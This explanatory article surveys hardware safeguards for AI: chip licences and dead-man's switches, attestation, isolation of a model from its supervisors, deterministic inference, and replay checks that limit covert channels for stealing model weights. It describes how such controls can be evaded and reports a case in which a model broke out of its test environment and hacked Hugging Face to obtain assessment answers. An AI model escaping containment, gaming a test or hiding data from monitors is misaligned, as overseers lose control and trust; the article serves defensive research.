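# Deterministic Inference and Hardware Fail-Safes as Safeguards for Powerful AI

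## What it means to secure a property in hardware

A hardware safeguard secures a property of an AI system, such as stopping on command or giving the same output for the same input, through the machine that runs the model rather than through the model's training. The machine includes the chips, the low-level code that drives them and the data centre around them. Some proposals would fix how a chip does its arithmetic, so that anyone can repeat a calculation exactly. Others would slow a chip down, halt it when it stops receiving permission to run, put a second processor in charge of it, or let it run only programs that come with a mathematical proof of safety. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (Ma and Forzani, 2026) reports that the proposals for enforcing rules are still mostly policy ideas rather than designs an engineer could build.

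Richard Ho, OpenAI's head of hardware, argued in a keynote in Santa Clara in September 2025 that safety "has to be built into the hardware", according to The Next Platform's *OpenAI Lays Out The Principles Of Global-Scale Computing*. He said that most safety work is in software and assumes that the hardware is secure and that people can shut it off. He didn't claim that they can't, but he said that "the models are really devious" and that he wanted to make sure. He proposed real-time kill switches in the systems that coordinate a cluster of chips, sensors in the silicon that detect unusual patterns of computing and memory use, and protected areas inside processors to enforce safety policies. Neither The Next Platform nor TechRadar's *'The models are really devious'* gives a design for any of them. OpenAI's (2026) announcement of Jalapeño, the first chip from Ho's hardware programme, was about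 speed and cost and did not mention a kill switch. The omission is weak evidence either way, since companies don't advertise every security feature.

Training adjusts the numbers inside a model until it tends to give good answers and decline bad requests, but an unusual enough prompt can get around this tendency. Ma and Forzani point out that such methods constrain what a model says but leave its capability intact. A circuit limits what any program can do. If no wire connects two blocks of memory, no program can move data between them, whoever or whatever wrote it, so the engineering argument does not depend on the program being devious. Computer security has long had a version of this argument. In *Hardware-Enabled Security*, a report for the US standards agency NIST, Bartock, Souppaya and colleagues (2022) write that software offers attackers more openings than hardware does, and that attackers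 can modify it fairly easily.

Moving a rule into hardware has two drawbacks. The first, which Bartock and colleagues point out, is that nobody can repair a circuit that nobody can change. The second is that a circuit can only act on things it can measure, such as clock cycles, energy, or bytes that cross a connection. Developers can at least try to train a model not to help anyone build a weapon, but no one knows how to wire that rule into a chip.

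### How a model produces text

Inference means running a trained model to produce output. A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The chip first processes the whole prompt and then generates the response token by token (OpenAI, *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference*, 2026).

At each step the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. Suppose the text so far is "The cat sat on the" and the only possible next tokens are "mat", with a score of 2, "sofa", with 1, and "roof", with 0. The program divides each score by a setting called the temperature, raises e to the power of each result, and scales the numbers this gives so that they add up to 1. At a temperature of 1, "mat" gets a probability of about 67 per cent, "sofa" 24 and "roof" 9. At a temperature of 0.5, "mat" rises to 87 per cent. At zero, by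 convention, the program always picks the token with the highest score.

The program then draws a number between 0 and 1. Anything up to 0.67 means "mat", anything from there to 0.91 means "sofa", and the rest means "roof". A draw of 0.70 gives "sofa", which the program adds to the text before starting the next step. The draws look random, but a fixed procedure computes the whole sequence from one starting number, the random seed, so the same seed always gives the same draws. In theory, the model, the prompt, the temperature and the seed therefore determine every word of the answer, though on real chips small rounding differences in the arithmetic can still change it.

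### Hashes, signatures, nonces and attestation

Many hardware safeguards need a chip to tell a genuine message from a fake, which it can do with ordinary cryptography. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short number. Changing one letter of the file produces a completely different hash, and nobody should be able, in practice, to find two files with the same hash. A digital signature uses a pair of keys. The holder of the private key can sign a message, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature but cannot make one. A nonce is a number used only once, so that an old message cannot pass for a new one.

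A licence, a signed and limited permission for a chip to keep working, combines all of these. The steps here follow Petrie's *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025), with some details from his *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024). In this example, the chip is number 42 and a regulator grants permission.

1. The chip generates a nonce, say 7731, and its owner passes the nonce to the regulator.
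2. The regulator writes "chip 42, nonce 7731, one day of use", hashes the message and signs the hash with its private key.
3. The chip hashes the message again and checks the signature with the regulator's public key, which the manufacturer wired into the circuit.
4. The chip compares the nonce and the chip number with its own, and checks that the allowance makes sense (a negative one fails).
5. If everything matches, the chip adds a day's worth of work to a counter. The counter runs down as the chip works, and at zero the chip halts.

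If the owner changes "one day" to "ten years" in a licence, the hash changes and the signature no longer matches. Yesterday's licence fails because it carries yesterday's nonce, and a licence for chip 42 does not work on chip 43. With real nonces of 128 bits, Petrie puts the chance that a new nonce matches any earlier licence at about 10^-25, even after 36 trillion licences. Some designs use a counter instead of a nonce. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes licence numbers that only go up, so the chip can reject any number lower than the last one.

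Attestation lets an outsider check which program was loaded on a chip, but not whether that program is any good. Before the program starts, a small piece of trusted code computes its hash, and the chip signs the hash with a private key. The outsider checks the signature and compares the hash with a list of approved programs. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, a reference document for internet engineers by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, gives the example of a bank's computer that might require attestation from another machine before dealing with it.

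Attestation also requires the chip to hold a secret, whereas checking a licence requires only a public key, which an attacker may read freely. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* explains that an owner who extracts the secret can load it onto another chip, which can then attest in the first chip's place.

### Fail-safes

A fail-safe is a mechanism that puts a system into a safe state when something fails or a signal is missing. A dead-man's switch is a fail-safe that lets the system run only as long as it keeps receiving permission. On many trains, for example, the driver has to keep a spring-loaded handle pressed. If the driver lets go for any reason, the spring pushes the handle back and the brakes come on.

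The licence counter above works the same way. Petrie prefers it to an "off" signal because a signal cannot reliably reach a chip that is shielded, offline and in an unknown place. Birkholz and colleagues describe a similar mechanism for ordinary computers, a watchdog timer in a protected part of the machine that forces a restart unless it keeps receiving fresh proof that the machine is healthy. It is meant to stop malicious software from keeping control of a device by blocking updates.

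Every dead-man's switch sometimes stops people who did nothing wrong. If the network goes down, licences stop arriving, so Petrie would make each one valid for days. If someone destroyed every copy of the regulator's private key, all the chips that depend on it would stop for good. Stopping a train is usually safe, but halting a chip is safe only if nothing important needs it. Ma and Forzani object to full shutdown partly because it also stops harmless work on the same chip.

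### The person who holds the chip and the model that runs on it

A threat model states who the attacker is and what the attacker can do. For hardware safeguards, the attacker could be a person or organisation that physically possesses the chip, or the AI model running on it.

Most of the early work focused on human adversaries. Petrie's main adversary is a secret project with a billion dollars that wants to unlock chips in bulk, and his harder case is a state that attacks the chips openly. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, consider companies that evade domestic rules, states that cheat on treaties, and outsiders or rogue employees who steal models. Ma and Forzani criticise the earlier proposals for guarding against someone who should not have the chip but not against a model on a chip whose owner is honest.

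*Guillotine* (Mickens, Radway and Netravali, 2025) treats the deployed model as the attacker. It proposes running the model on its own processor cores, with no physical connection to the memory of the cores that supervise it, and adding physical fail-safes as a backup, such as a machine that disconnects the network cables. Fox Business' *OpenAI co-founder warns AI models are becoming harder to control* describes a real case from 2026, in which an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, apparently to get the answers to an assessment.

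A human attacker can open the case, fire a laser at the circuit or swap a part. A model can't do any of that directly, but it may work continuously inside the software around the chip, and it may persuade a technician to carry out the physical attack. Mickens and colleagues plan for this with regular human inspections that look for both added and altered hardware.

A safeguard against one attacker may do little against the other. For example, the licence stops a thief, because the regulator will not sign for a stolen chip. But a misbehaving model on a legitimate chip can keep running, because the chip gets a new licence every day until somebody notices the misbehaviour and the regulator stops signing.

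Deterrence has a similar gap. Petrie and Aarne argue that a safeguard is secure enough when most attackers would lose more than they gained by breaking it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) likewise holds that a safeguard against states can be sufficient if attacks on it leave evidence. Both arguments assume that attackers care about their losses or about getting caught, which seems reasonable for a company or a government but much less certain for a model.

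Ma and Forzani allow for both attackers, acting together or separately. They give the human physical access to the chip, but their conclusions depend heavily on the assumption that neither attacker can alter its circuits.

### What a guarantee rests on

A hardware guarantee can rest on a hardness assumption, a physical assumption and a correct specification. Many designs need all of them at once.

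The licence depends on a hardness assumption, which is an unproved belief that nobody can solve a particular mathematical problem in a practical amount of time. The regulator's public key fully determines its private key, so a computer with unlimited time could try every candidate until it found the right one. With known methods on ordinary computers, this would take far too long to be practical, but nobody has proved that no shortcut exists. Anyone who finds one can sign licences for every chip that trusts the key, without touching the chips or leaving a trace. Petrie lists this among the possible attacks and suggests combining several algorithms in one chip, including some that should resist quantum computers. The risk is current, because in 2026 AI models found mathematical weaknesses in cryptography now in use.

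Some security does not depend on a computation being hard. If the regulator and the chip share a secret list of random passwords, one for each day, nothing the attacker has seen determines tomorrow's password. Even with the largest computer in the world, the attacker can only guess. Petrie sketches a circuit based on this idea. It holds 10,000 secret bits, and each nonce selects 50 of them to form the licence. After five years, old licences have exposed about half the secret, so a typical new licence contains 25 bits that the attacker doesn't know. Finding them would take about 2^25 guesses, or roughly a year at one guess per second.

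The estimate holds if the nonce stays the same while the attacker guesses. If the chip issues a fresh nonce for each attempt, the attacker gets each requested bit right three times in four and all 50 right about once in 1.8 million attempts, so the attack takes weeks instead of a year. More secret bits would fix that. Faster computers don't help the attacker in either case, because the chip limits the rate of guessing.

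The password scheme does need the secret to stay secret. This rests on the physical assumption that an attacker cannot read, alter or replace the hardware without being stopped or noticed. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* distinguishes between tamper-proof hardware, which defeats every relevant attacker, tamper-resistant hardware, which defeats only those with smaller budgets, and tamper-evident hardware, which only lets an inspector see that someone has tampered with it.

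A mathematically sound security mechanism can still fail if a physical assumption behind it is wrong. Petrie and Aarne describe attackers who disturb a chip's voltage just as it checks a signature, so that a forged signature passes. Such an attack usually has to be repeated on each chip, so the effort required depends on the attacker's goal. Evading a licensing scheme may require breaking thousands of chips, while stealing a model may require breaking only one. Sabotage at the factory is more dangerous because, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out, it can spread through an entire production run.

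The specification states exactly what the mechanism enforces. *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a survey of research priorities in AI safety, distinguishes verification, which means checking whether a system meets its specification, from validation, which means checking whether the specification was what people needed. Even a formal proof provides only verification, and only "given specified assumptions". Volkswagen's diesel cars, which Petrie and Aarne cite as a case of deception, illustrate the gap because they passed the emissions test but polluted on the road.

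A government might, for example, limit how fast data can move between groups of AI chips in order to prevent very large training runs. Developers could then learn to train across slow connections, a technique that *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* expects to improve. The large training run could then go ahead even though every chip obeys its limit and nobody has broken a signature or opened a case.

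## Making a language model give the same answer every time

A hosted model can give different answers to the same prompt, even at temperature zero. With deterministic inference, the same model, input and seed produce bit-for-bit identical output on every run. This is the mildest of the hardware proposals because it doesn't stop or forbid anything, but some of the stricter checks depend on it.

The best-known explanation of the variation is *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), by Horace He and Thinking Machines Lab, an American AI company. It traces the problem to kernels, small programs that each carry out one operation, such as multiplying two matrices, on a graphics chip (GPU).

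### Why the order of additions matters

Chips store most of a model's numbers in floating-point form, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and an exponent that places the decimal point. If a chip could keep only three digits, 1230 + 23.4 would come out as 1250 instead of 1253.4. Which digits get lost depends on which numbers meet first. Thinking Machines Lab gives an example that anyone can try in the programming language Python, where 1e20 means a 1 followed by 20 zeros:

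- (0.1 + 1e20) - 1e20 gives 0
- 0.1 + (1e20 - 1e20) gives 0.1

In the top line, 0.1 is too small to register next to 1e20, so it is lost before the subtraction. In the bottom line, the two large numbers cancel first, so 0.1 remains. Floating-point addition is therefore non-associative, meaning that moving the brackets can change the total. When the lab added the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders, it got 102 different totals.

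A language model performs billions of additions for every token, and each one may introduce a rounding error. If the additions happened in the same order every time, the errors would be the same too, and nobody would notice them. So when rounding makes the answers differ, something must be changing the order between runs.

### What changes the order

Thinking Machines Lab rejects the usual explanation, which is that a model's answers vary because GPU cores work concurrently. If each core added its part to a shared total as soon as it finished, the order of addition would depend on which core finished first. But when the lab multiplied the same two matrices on a GPU a thousand times, it got identical bits every time, which would be very unlikely if the order varied. Adding parts in whatever order the cores finish requires an operation called the atomic add, which is usually absent when a model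 generates text. There are normally enough separate sums for each core to have its own, and where several cores share a sum, the kernel can combine their parts in a fixed order.

Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, found an exception when testing models that store their weights as small whole numbers to save memory. One of the kernels that unpack those weights uses atomic adds, and repeated runs with that kernel diverged. The same model gave identical results with a different kernel.

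On an ordinary server, what varies is how many other people are using it. The effect on a single answer builds up in five steps:

1. The server processes many requests together in a batch, to keep the chip busy. More traffic means a larger batch.
2. The size of the batch determines how the kernel divides up the work. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CoRun*, illustrate this with a row of four numbers. If the row is alone in the batch, two cores share it and compute (a + b) + (c + d). If there are four rows, each core takes whole rows and computes a + b + c + d from left to right.
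3. The two orders round differently, so the scores of the candidate tokens differ slightly.
4. If two tokens are almost tied, the difference can put the other one on top.
5. The model continues from the new token, and the rest of the answer can go somewhere else.

Cankaya saw results change with the number of neighbouring requests in a batch, but never with the words in them. Repeating the whole batch exactly would give the same answers, but a user has no way to arrange that.

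A long answer is likely to contain several near-ties, even though they are rare at any one token. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (Cooper, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) measured the gap between the two highest scores at 2.6 million points in generated text. The typical gap was between 4 and 19, depending on the model (in the cat example, "mat" led "sofa" by 1). But the gap was below 0.1 at about 1 per cent of points, and below 0.001 at about one in 10,000. A 2,000-token answer would therefore have about 20 points where the gap is below 0.1.

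### A thousand identical requests

Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, 1,000 times at temperature zero, and let each answer run to 1,000 tokens. It got 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, through the words "Feynman was born on May 11, 1918, in". Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City".

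The lab then replaced the kernels with batch-invariant ones, which give a request the same result whatever else is in the batch. All 1,000 answers were identical. The change affects the three operations that add up long lists of numbers.

Normalisation rescales the numbers that represent a token, which requires adding up their squares. The batch-invariant kernel assigns each token to one core, which computes the whole sum. When the batch is small, this leaves some cores idle. An ordinary kernel would use them by splitting each sum across several cores, but the batch-invariant kernel doesn't, because splitting changes the order of addition.

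A matrix multiplication kernel cuts the result into rectangular tiles and assigns them to cores. Ordinary software changes the tile sizes, and even the chip instructions, when the batch changes size. The lab used one configuration for every batch size, which made its kernel about 20 per cent slower than Nvidia's own library.

Attention is harder to make repeatable. In this operation, the model compares the current token with all the earlier ones and adds up a weighted mix of their contents. In a long conversation, that sum is too slow for one core, so an ordinary kernel divides it evenly into however many pieces would keep the chip busy. A sum over 1,000 earlier tokens might become four pieces of 250 in one run and two of 500 in another, which changes the order of addition. The lab fixed the size of the pieces instead of their number. With a size of 256, 1,000 tokens always become three full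 pieces and one of 232. The software also has to treat stored and new tokens as one sequence. With blocks of 32, for example, 128 tokens fill exactly four blocks, but 80 stored tokens and 48 new ones handled separately take up five, which changes the order again.

In a speed test with the smaller Qwen3-8B, an ordinary server took 26 seconds to answer 1,000 requests. The first deterministic version took 55 seconds, and one with a better attention kernel took 42.

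### The effect on training

Determinism helps with reinforcement learning, in which a model writes answers, a program grades them, and training makes the tokens in good answers more likely. Developers usually generate the answers with one program, built for speed, and train with another. The two programs round numbers differently and so compute slightly different probabilities for each token. In effect, the training program is updating a slightly different model from the one that wrote the answers.

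In Thinking Machines Lab's experiment on maths problems, this mismatch made the model's reward collapse partway through training. Training went smoothly when the two programs agreed bit for bit, but also with a standard statistical correction and no determinism, so determinism is one of several fixes. Later groups also found that determinism stabilised training. In a test reported in *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026), the average reward of an ordinary run fell from 0.733 to 0.436 within about 200 steps, while the deterministic run reached 0.843.

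Unlike most other safeguards, deterministic inference gives companies a commercial reason to adopt it. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a large Chinese model, describes using batch-invariant kernels throughout training and inference for debugging, stability and consistent training. It reports "minimal" performance overhead.

### Bringing the cost down

Two popular open-source programs for running language models, SGLang and vLLM, soon added deterministic modes. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reported an average slowdown of about 34 per cent, compared with the 62 per cent implied by Thinking Machines Lab's 42 seconds. Zhao and colleagues found larger slowdowns on other workloads, where batch-invariant kernels could cut the number of tokens a server produces per second by up to 74 per cent.

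Their own system, CoRun, keeps the fast kernels and controls the batch instead. It processes each new prompt alone, then pads the batch with dummy entries to keep its size constant while the model generates answers. A kernel adds numbers in the same order when the batch size doesn't change. In one measurement, a step that took 19.4 milliseconds on an ordinary server took 88.4 with batch-invariant kernels and 32.6 with CoRun.

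Xin and colleagues noticed that many fast kernels are already batch-invariant, and that answers vary because the software switches between kernels as the batch changes. Their program, Detent, analyses the switching code, finds the few values through which the batch can affect it (six for one 70-billion-parameter model) and fixes them in advance. Detent took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per token as an ordinary server, while the deterministic modes of SGLang and vLLM took 1.67 to 10.3 times as long. However, somebody has to tune the fixed values to the expected traffic. When the values were worst matched to the traffic, a request took more than four times as long as it would have with the right ones.

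They also compared Detent with *LLM-42* (2026), a system that generates tokens with fast kernels, checks them against a slower fixed-order run and rolls back any mismatch. This lets a server limit the extra work to requests that need determinism. Detent was still faster in live serving when just 2 per cent of requests needed determinism, though LLM-42 was slightly faster on some offline jobs.

These tests used different models and machines, so their figures aren't exactly comparable. Still, in a little over a year the overhead fell from more than half to well under a fifth in the better cases, and overhead alone is no longer a strong argument against deterministic inference.

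The shipped modes may not be fully deterministic. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, compared the scores that vLLM and SGLang computed for the same text under different conditions, such as a different batch size or a prompt processed in smaller chunks. On Llama 3.1 8B, the scores matched every time in three of the four deterministic set-ups. On Gemma 3 4B, all four set-ups showed mismatches in every category of test. Xin and colleagues had found the same modes batch-invariant, but on other models, so passing a test on one model does not show that a mode will pass on another.

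Qin and colleagues therefore built an engine, Vosti, with a machine-checked proof that its results don't depend on scheduling, batching or stored tokens. Vosti's results matched in all 5,488 comparisons across seven models. The proof is about 65,000 lines long, for 14,000 lines of engine code. It covers a single GPU and assumes that the compiler and the chip work correctly.

### Different splits and different chips

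Large models don't fit on one GPU, so operators split them over several, and the number of GPUs affects the order of addition too. To add eight numbers, one GPU might go from left to right, while two GPUs would each add four and then combine the totals. Batch-invariant kernels don't prevent this difference, because it doesn't come from a change in the batch.

Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch*, solve this by always adding in pairs, then pairs of pairs, and so on: ((1 + 2) + (3 + 4)) + ((5 + 6) + (7 + 8)). Two GPUs can each take half of this tree, or four can each take one pair, without changing the grouping. They tested 12 combinations of batch size and number of GPUs on competition maths problems. Ordinary inference with Qwen3-8B gave 12 different answers per problem, batch-invariant kernels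 alone gave about 8, and the tree gave 1. The tree method made inference 22 to 63 per cent slower than usual.

Getting the same answer on different types of chip is harder. Nvidia's GPUs do most of their multiplication in special circuits called tensor cores. Nvidia does not document how these circuits round numbers internally, and it changes the rounding between generations. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which multiplying two rows of four numbers produces 0 on one GPU, the L40S, and 0.0020 on another, the A100. Cooper and colleagues compared three types of GPU and found that between 31 and 100 per cent of test problems, depending on the model and the test, did not produce the same text on all three.

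Cooper and colleagues avoid tensor cores for most of the work and use plain multiply-and-add instructions, for which the international standard IEEE 754 specifies every bit of the result. This sacrifices speed, since tensor cores are at least ten times faster for some calculations, according to Badash and colleagues. In 11 of 12 combinations of model and test, the results showed no differences between chips. The twelfth differed in a single problem, because of an attention kernel that the group had not replaced. For the operations it covers, the guarantee's only physical assumption is that each chip does standard arithmetic correctly.

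*Demystifying Numerical Instability in LLM Inference* (2026) proposes a method that takes less computation, which is to shrink the rounding errors until they are too small to flip a token. Cooper and colleagues' measurements suggest that this makes flips rare but not impossible. The number of near-ties within a small gap is proportional to the size of the gap, so errors ten times smaller cause a tenth as many flips.

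An auditor who only wants to check a result can also emulate the chips without changing them. Badash and colleagues used chosen test sums to work out the hidden rounding rules of three generations of tensor cores, then reproduced large matrix multiplications exactly on an ordinary processor. Cankaya reproduced the intermediate results of a small language model bit for bit. Emulation is slow, but an auditor needs to check only a sample.

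Outside such work, most guarantees cover one model on one type of chip with one version of the software. *BlockLock* (2026), for instance, treats each GPU design as a separate deployment with its own guarantee. Most of the research also focuses on text generation. *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) measured the same dependence on the batch in image generators and reported no known evaluation of an equivalent fix.

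### What repeatability is good for

Suppose a model deletes a customer's files during a long task. If inference is not deterministic, the engineers may rerun the task and see nothing go wrong. If they then change something, they can't tell whether they fixed the fault or got lucky. With deterministic inference and a full record of the inputs, including whatever the model's tools returned, they can recreate the failure exactly and examine the model's internal numbers when it happened.

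Determinism also makes tests exact. Xin and colleagues gave an ordinary SGLang server 1,319 school maths problems at three levels of traffic. The model's final answer changed on 33 of them, though its accuracy stayed at about 94 per cent. A developer who updated the software on that server and saw 20 answers change would learn very little, because a change in traffic could have caused them. On a deterministic server, a single changed answer would show that the update had an effect.

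Audits benefit most from determinism. Cankaya lists what a company would have to record for an outsider to reproduce its outputs: the type of chip, the exact model weights, how the model was split, the software versions and the size of every batch. If the outputs still don't match, the company can't blame rounding, so either the record is false or something has altered the software. If a company falsifies one record in a thousand, checking 3,200 randomly chosen records has a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one false record, however many records there are.

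Batch-invariant kernels make a model's output independent of batch size, so an auditor can't use the output to check whether the company reported that size truthfully or to detect extra, unreported work in the batch. Cankaya suggests that regulators might prefer kernels whose output varies with whatever they want to monitor. Audits need results that someone else can reproduce, but those results can still change with the traffic.

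### Repeatable does not mean safe

Deterministic inference concerns only the model's arithmetic, so it works as well for a very capable model as for a weak one, provided the model cannot tamper with the software that runs it. For the same reason, it does not limit what the model does. Qin and colleagues point out that an engine which always returned zeros would be perfectly deterministic. A model that gives the same dangerous instructions to everyone who asks in the right way would be deterministic too. Determinism can also help an attacker, because a prompt that gets past the model's training once will do so every time under the same settings.

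Determinism also doesn't show how a model will respond to prompts that nobody has tried. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 100,000^100, or 10^500, possible prompts of 100 tokens. A trillion tests per second since the Big Bang would have covered fewer than 10^30 of them. Most possible prompts are gibberish, but there are still far too many sensible ones to test. There is no general shortcut either, because mathematicians have proved that no method can predict the behaviour of every deterministic program.

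Testers can still estimate how often a model fails. If 3,000 randomly chosen prompts cause no failures, the failure rate for prompts of that kind is probably below 0.1 per cent. But this estimate works just as well without determinism, and it offers little protection against an attacker, who does not choose prompts at random.

Even a prompt that looks familiar may be new to the model. Cooper and colleagues noticed that the software for Llama 3.2 inserts the current date into a part of the prompt that users don't normally see. When a series of tests ran past midnight, up to 38 per cent of the outputs differed because of the date change alone. Strictly speaking, then, a test result from one day doesn't cover the same prompt on the next. AI agents that read web pages and emails will almost never receive the same input twice.

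Some researchers object to determinism itself. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) claims in its subtitle that "Deterministic Inference Kills" and calls variability the heartbeat of artificial cognition. Testing a model only at temperature zero is dangerous, because a model that gives a harmful answer once in a thousand samples may look harmless in a single run. Deterministic inference also works at higher temperatures, so testers can draw a thousand answers with different seeds and reproduce any harmful one from its seed.

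The best argument for determinism as a safeguard is that some other checks require it and others can be stricter with it. Badash and colleagues note that the cryptographic methods for proving that a server did a computation correctly assume the computation is deterministic. *DiFR* (2025) observes that if the hardware and software are fixed and deterministic, a verifier can run the model again and check whether the results are equal. *DiFR* also proposes a way to verify inference when the results vary, but the verifier then has to accept any result that is close enough. Badash and colleagues warn that a dishonest provider could hide harmful changes within that margin. The same margin leaves room for secret messages in a model's output.

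## Replaying a model's output to check for hidden data

A company that offers a model to the public has to let large amounts of text out of its data centre. A hacker who controls the server that runs the model could steal the model's weights by hiding them in answers that look ordinary. This kind of hidden route is called a covert channel. Filters that search for strange text catch only crude attempts, because an altered answer can still read normally.

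Replay verification checks for a different sign of tampering, which is output the model would not have produced. The company records each prompt, answer and random seed, then re-runs a sample of them on a machine it trusts and compares the answers. In *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) calculated how many bits of data a thief could still hide. A thief who can choose freely between two tokens can hide one bit, and a choice among eight can hide three. A free choice from the whole vocabulary of Qwen3-30B-A3B, about 152,000 tokens, can hide 17. If the model, prompt and seed allow only one token, that token can't carry hidden data.

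### Why the seed matters

In the cat example, a random draw of 0.70 gave "sofa". A verifier who has the seed knows the draw, so they can accept only "sofa". Without the seed, they would also have to accept "mat" or "roof", since the model gives each a real chance.

The serving program vLLM draws the token in a different way that gives the same probabilities. It uses the seed to generate a random number for each possible token, adds that number to the token's score and picks the token with the highest total. If the random numbers for "mat", "sofa" and "roof" are 0.1, 1.4 and 0.3, the totals are 2.1, 2.4 and 0.3, so vLLM picks "sofa".

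On an ordinary server, rounding can still flip a near-tie between tokens, but this is rare. Rinberg and colleagues sent one prompt to OpenAI's 4o-mini 1,000 times with the same seed and merged the answers into a tree that branches wherever they differ. About 95 per cent of the points in the tree had only one continuation. On a Llama model they ran themselves, the figure was 99.8 per cent. *DiFR*, a companion paper, reports that more than 98 per cent of tokens matched when the verifier used the provider's seed. Where tokens differed, usually only two or three were plausible.

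### Scoring each token

Honest servers also produce some mismatches, so the verifier estimates how likely it is that rounding caused each one. Suppose the server sent "mat" in the example above, where "mat" trails "sofa" by 0.3. If rounding typically moves each total by 0.01, the chance that it closed a gap of 0.3 is practically zero, so the token looks suspicious. If the gap had been 0.01, the chance would have been about one in four, and the verifier would have let the token pass.

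Rinberg and colleagues set a threshold for this likelihood. The number of tokens above the threshold limits how much hidden data a position in the answer can carry. A position with only one such token can carry none, and a position with two can carry at most one bit.

The estimate is imperfect. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, about 0.1 per cent of honest tokens got the worst possible score. The group therefore added a second test, based on how the model ranked the token before the random numbers were applied. With a cut-off of eight, a token that fails the first test but ranks in the model's top eight counts as "suspicious" and can carry at most three bits. A token that fails both tests counts as "dangerous" and might carry the full 17 bits.

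### The verification server

The replay needs its own server, separate from the one that the hacker may control. The system works in three steps:

1. A gateway logs every prompt and answer, along with the seed and the versions of the model and the code.
2. The verification server picks records at random, replays them and scores the tokens.
3. The security team investigates records with too many unlikely tokens. It might slow down or isolate the machines that produced them.

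Checking an answer is typically three to ten times faster than generating it, because the verifier already has the whole text and can process all the tokens in one pass instead of one at a time. It always continues from the token the server actually sent, so one mismatch doesn't affect later checks. Since no customer is waiting, the verification server can also run simple, slow code that is easier to inspect. A cryptographic proof of correct computation would remove the need to trust a second server, but *DiFR* reports that one such method takes about 44 minutes per token for a model with 7 billion parameters.

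The same replay finds ordinary faults, which gives companies another reason to build it. *DiFR* mentions a bug at Anthropic that put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English prompts and went unnoticed for weeks. In *DiFR*'s tests, 300 tokens were enough to identify, almost without error, a server that had rounded the model's weights to 4 bits each. A variant that compares the model's internal numbers needed only two tokens, but it doesn't check how the server picked its tokens. A hacker could write any text, run the real model over it and submit matching numbers, so the variant can't replace the token check as a defence against hidden data.

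Replay is less sensitive when the verifier's hardware differs from the hardware that ran the model. When Qwen3-30B-A3B ran on one type of GPU and the verifier on another, *DiFR*'s basic score could not reliably detect a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0. Neither group tested speculative decoding, a common way to speed up inference in which a small model drafts tokens for the large one to check. Rinberg and colleagues expect some versions of it to widen the covert channel.

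### What the theorems limit

Rinberg and colleagues describe the theft as a game. The attacker receives a random seed and a random string of bits, which stands for the weights, and writes an answer. The replay check either blocks the answer or lets it through. An accomplice outside then tries to reconstruct the string from the answer. The attacker wins if the answer gets through and the accomplice gets every bit right. A good check rarely blocks honest answers and gives the attacker little better chance of winning than if the accomplice had guessed.

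The most general theorem holds even if the accomplice knows the seed and both the attacker and the accomplice have unlimited computing power, so it doesn't depend on a hardness assumption. Under this theorem, an answer can carry no more bits than it takes to number all the answers that the check would accept. If the check would accept about 1,000 versions of an answer (2^10), the answer can carry at most 10 bits. An attacker who tries to send 30 bits through it would succeed at most about once in a million attempts (2^10 / 2^30).

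Less can leak if the accomplice does not know the seed. For this case, the group uses a simplified model in which a random 2 per cent of positions allow two tokens and the rest allow one. If the server lacks the time to search through many possible answers, it can exploit little more than the positions with two options, and so leaks about 0.02 bits per token.

In a stricter design, a trusted system hands out the random numbers one token at a time, so the server must commit to each token before it can determine what the next one should be. With the same values, the paper's formula for this design gives 0.86 bits per token, which must be a mistake, since the paper presents it as the stronger limit. To an accomplice without the seed, each token looks like a coin toss whose result the attacker can choose 2 per cent of the time, so it comes out the way the attacker wants 51 per cent of the time.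 By direct calculation, a channel this noisy carries about 0.0003 bits per token.

Both figures assume that free positions are rare and random, and an attacker might find prompts that produce many more of them.

### What the company has to trust

The theorems apply only if the system around the model works as described. The main assumptions are:

- The verification server runs the right code and doesn't leak the weights itself.
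- The gateway logs every message exactly as it leaves the data centre.
- The attacker can't predict or influence which records the server will check.
- The attacker can't choose the seeds. Otherwise it could pick among several correct answers, and the replay would find nothing wrong.
- The attacker has no other way out, such as the timing of messages, a backup copy or a stolen disk.

These assumptions mostly concern hardware and organisation rather than mathematics. The weakest may be the one about the verification server, because a hacker who got into the inference server might get into that one too. To guard against this, Rinberg and colleagues suggest isolated hardware, separate teams, or a copy of the code from before the break-in.

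### Results on four models

The group tested two Llama models and two Qwen models, with 3 to 30 billion parameters, on 500 prompts from real conversations. On the largest, Qwen3-30B-A3B, the check reduced the capacity for hidden data to less than 0.5 per cent of an unchecked channel's. This is less than 0.1 bits per token, or roughly one bit every 12 tokens. The estimate is for the worst case, in which the accomplice knows the seed.

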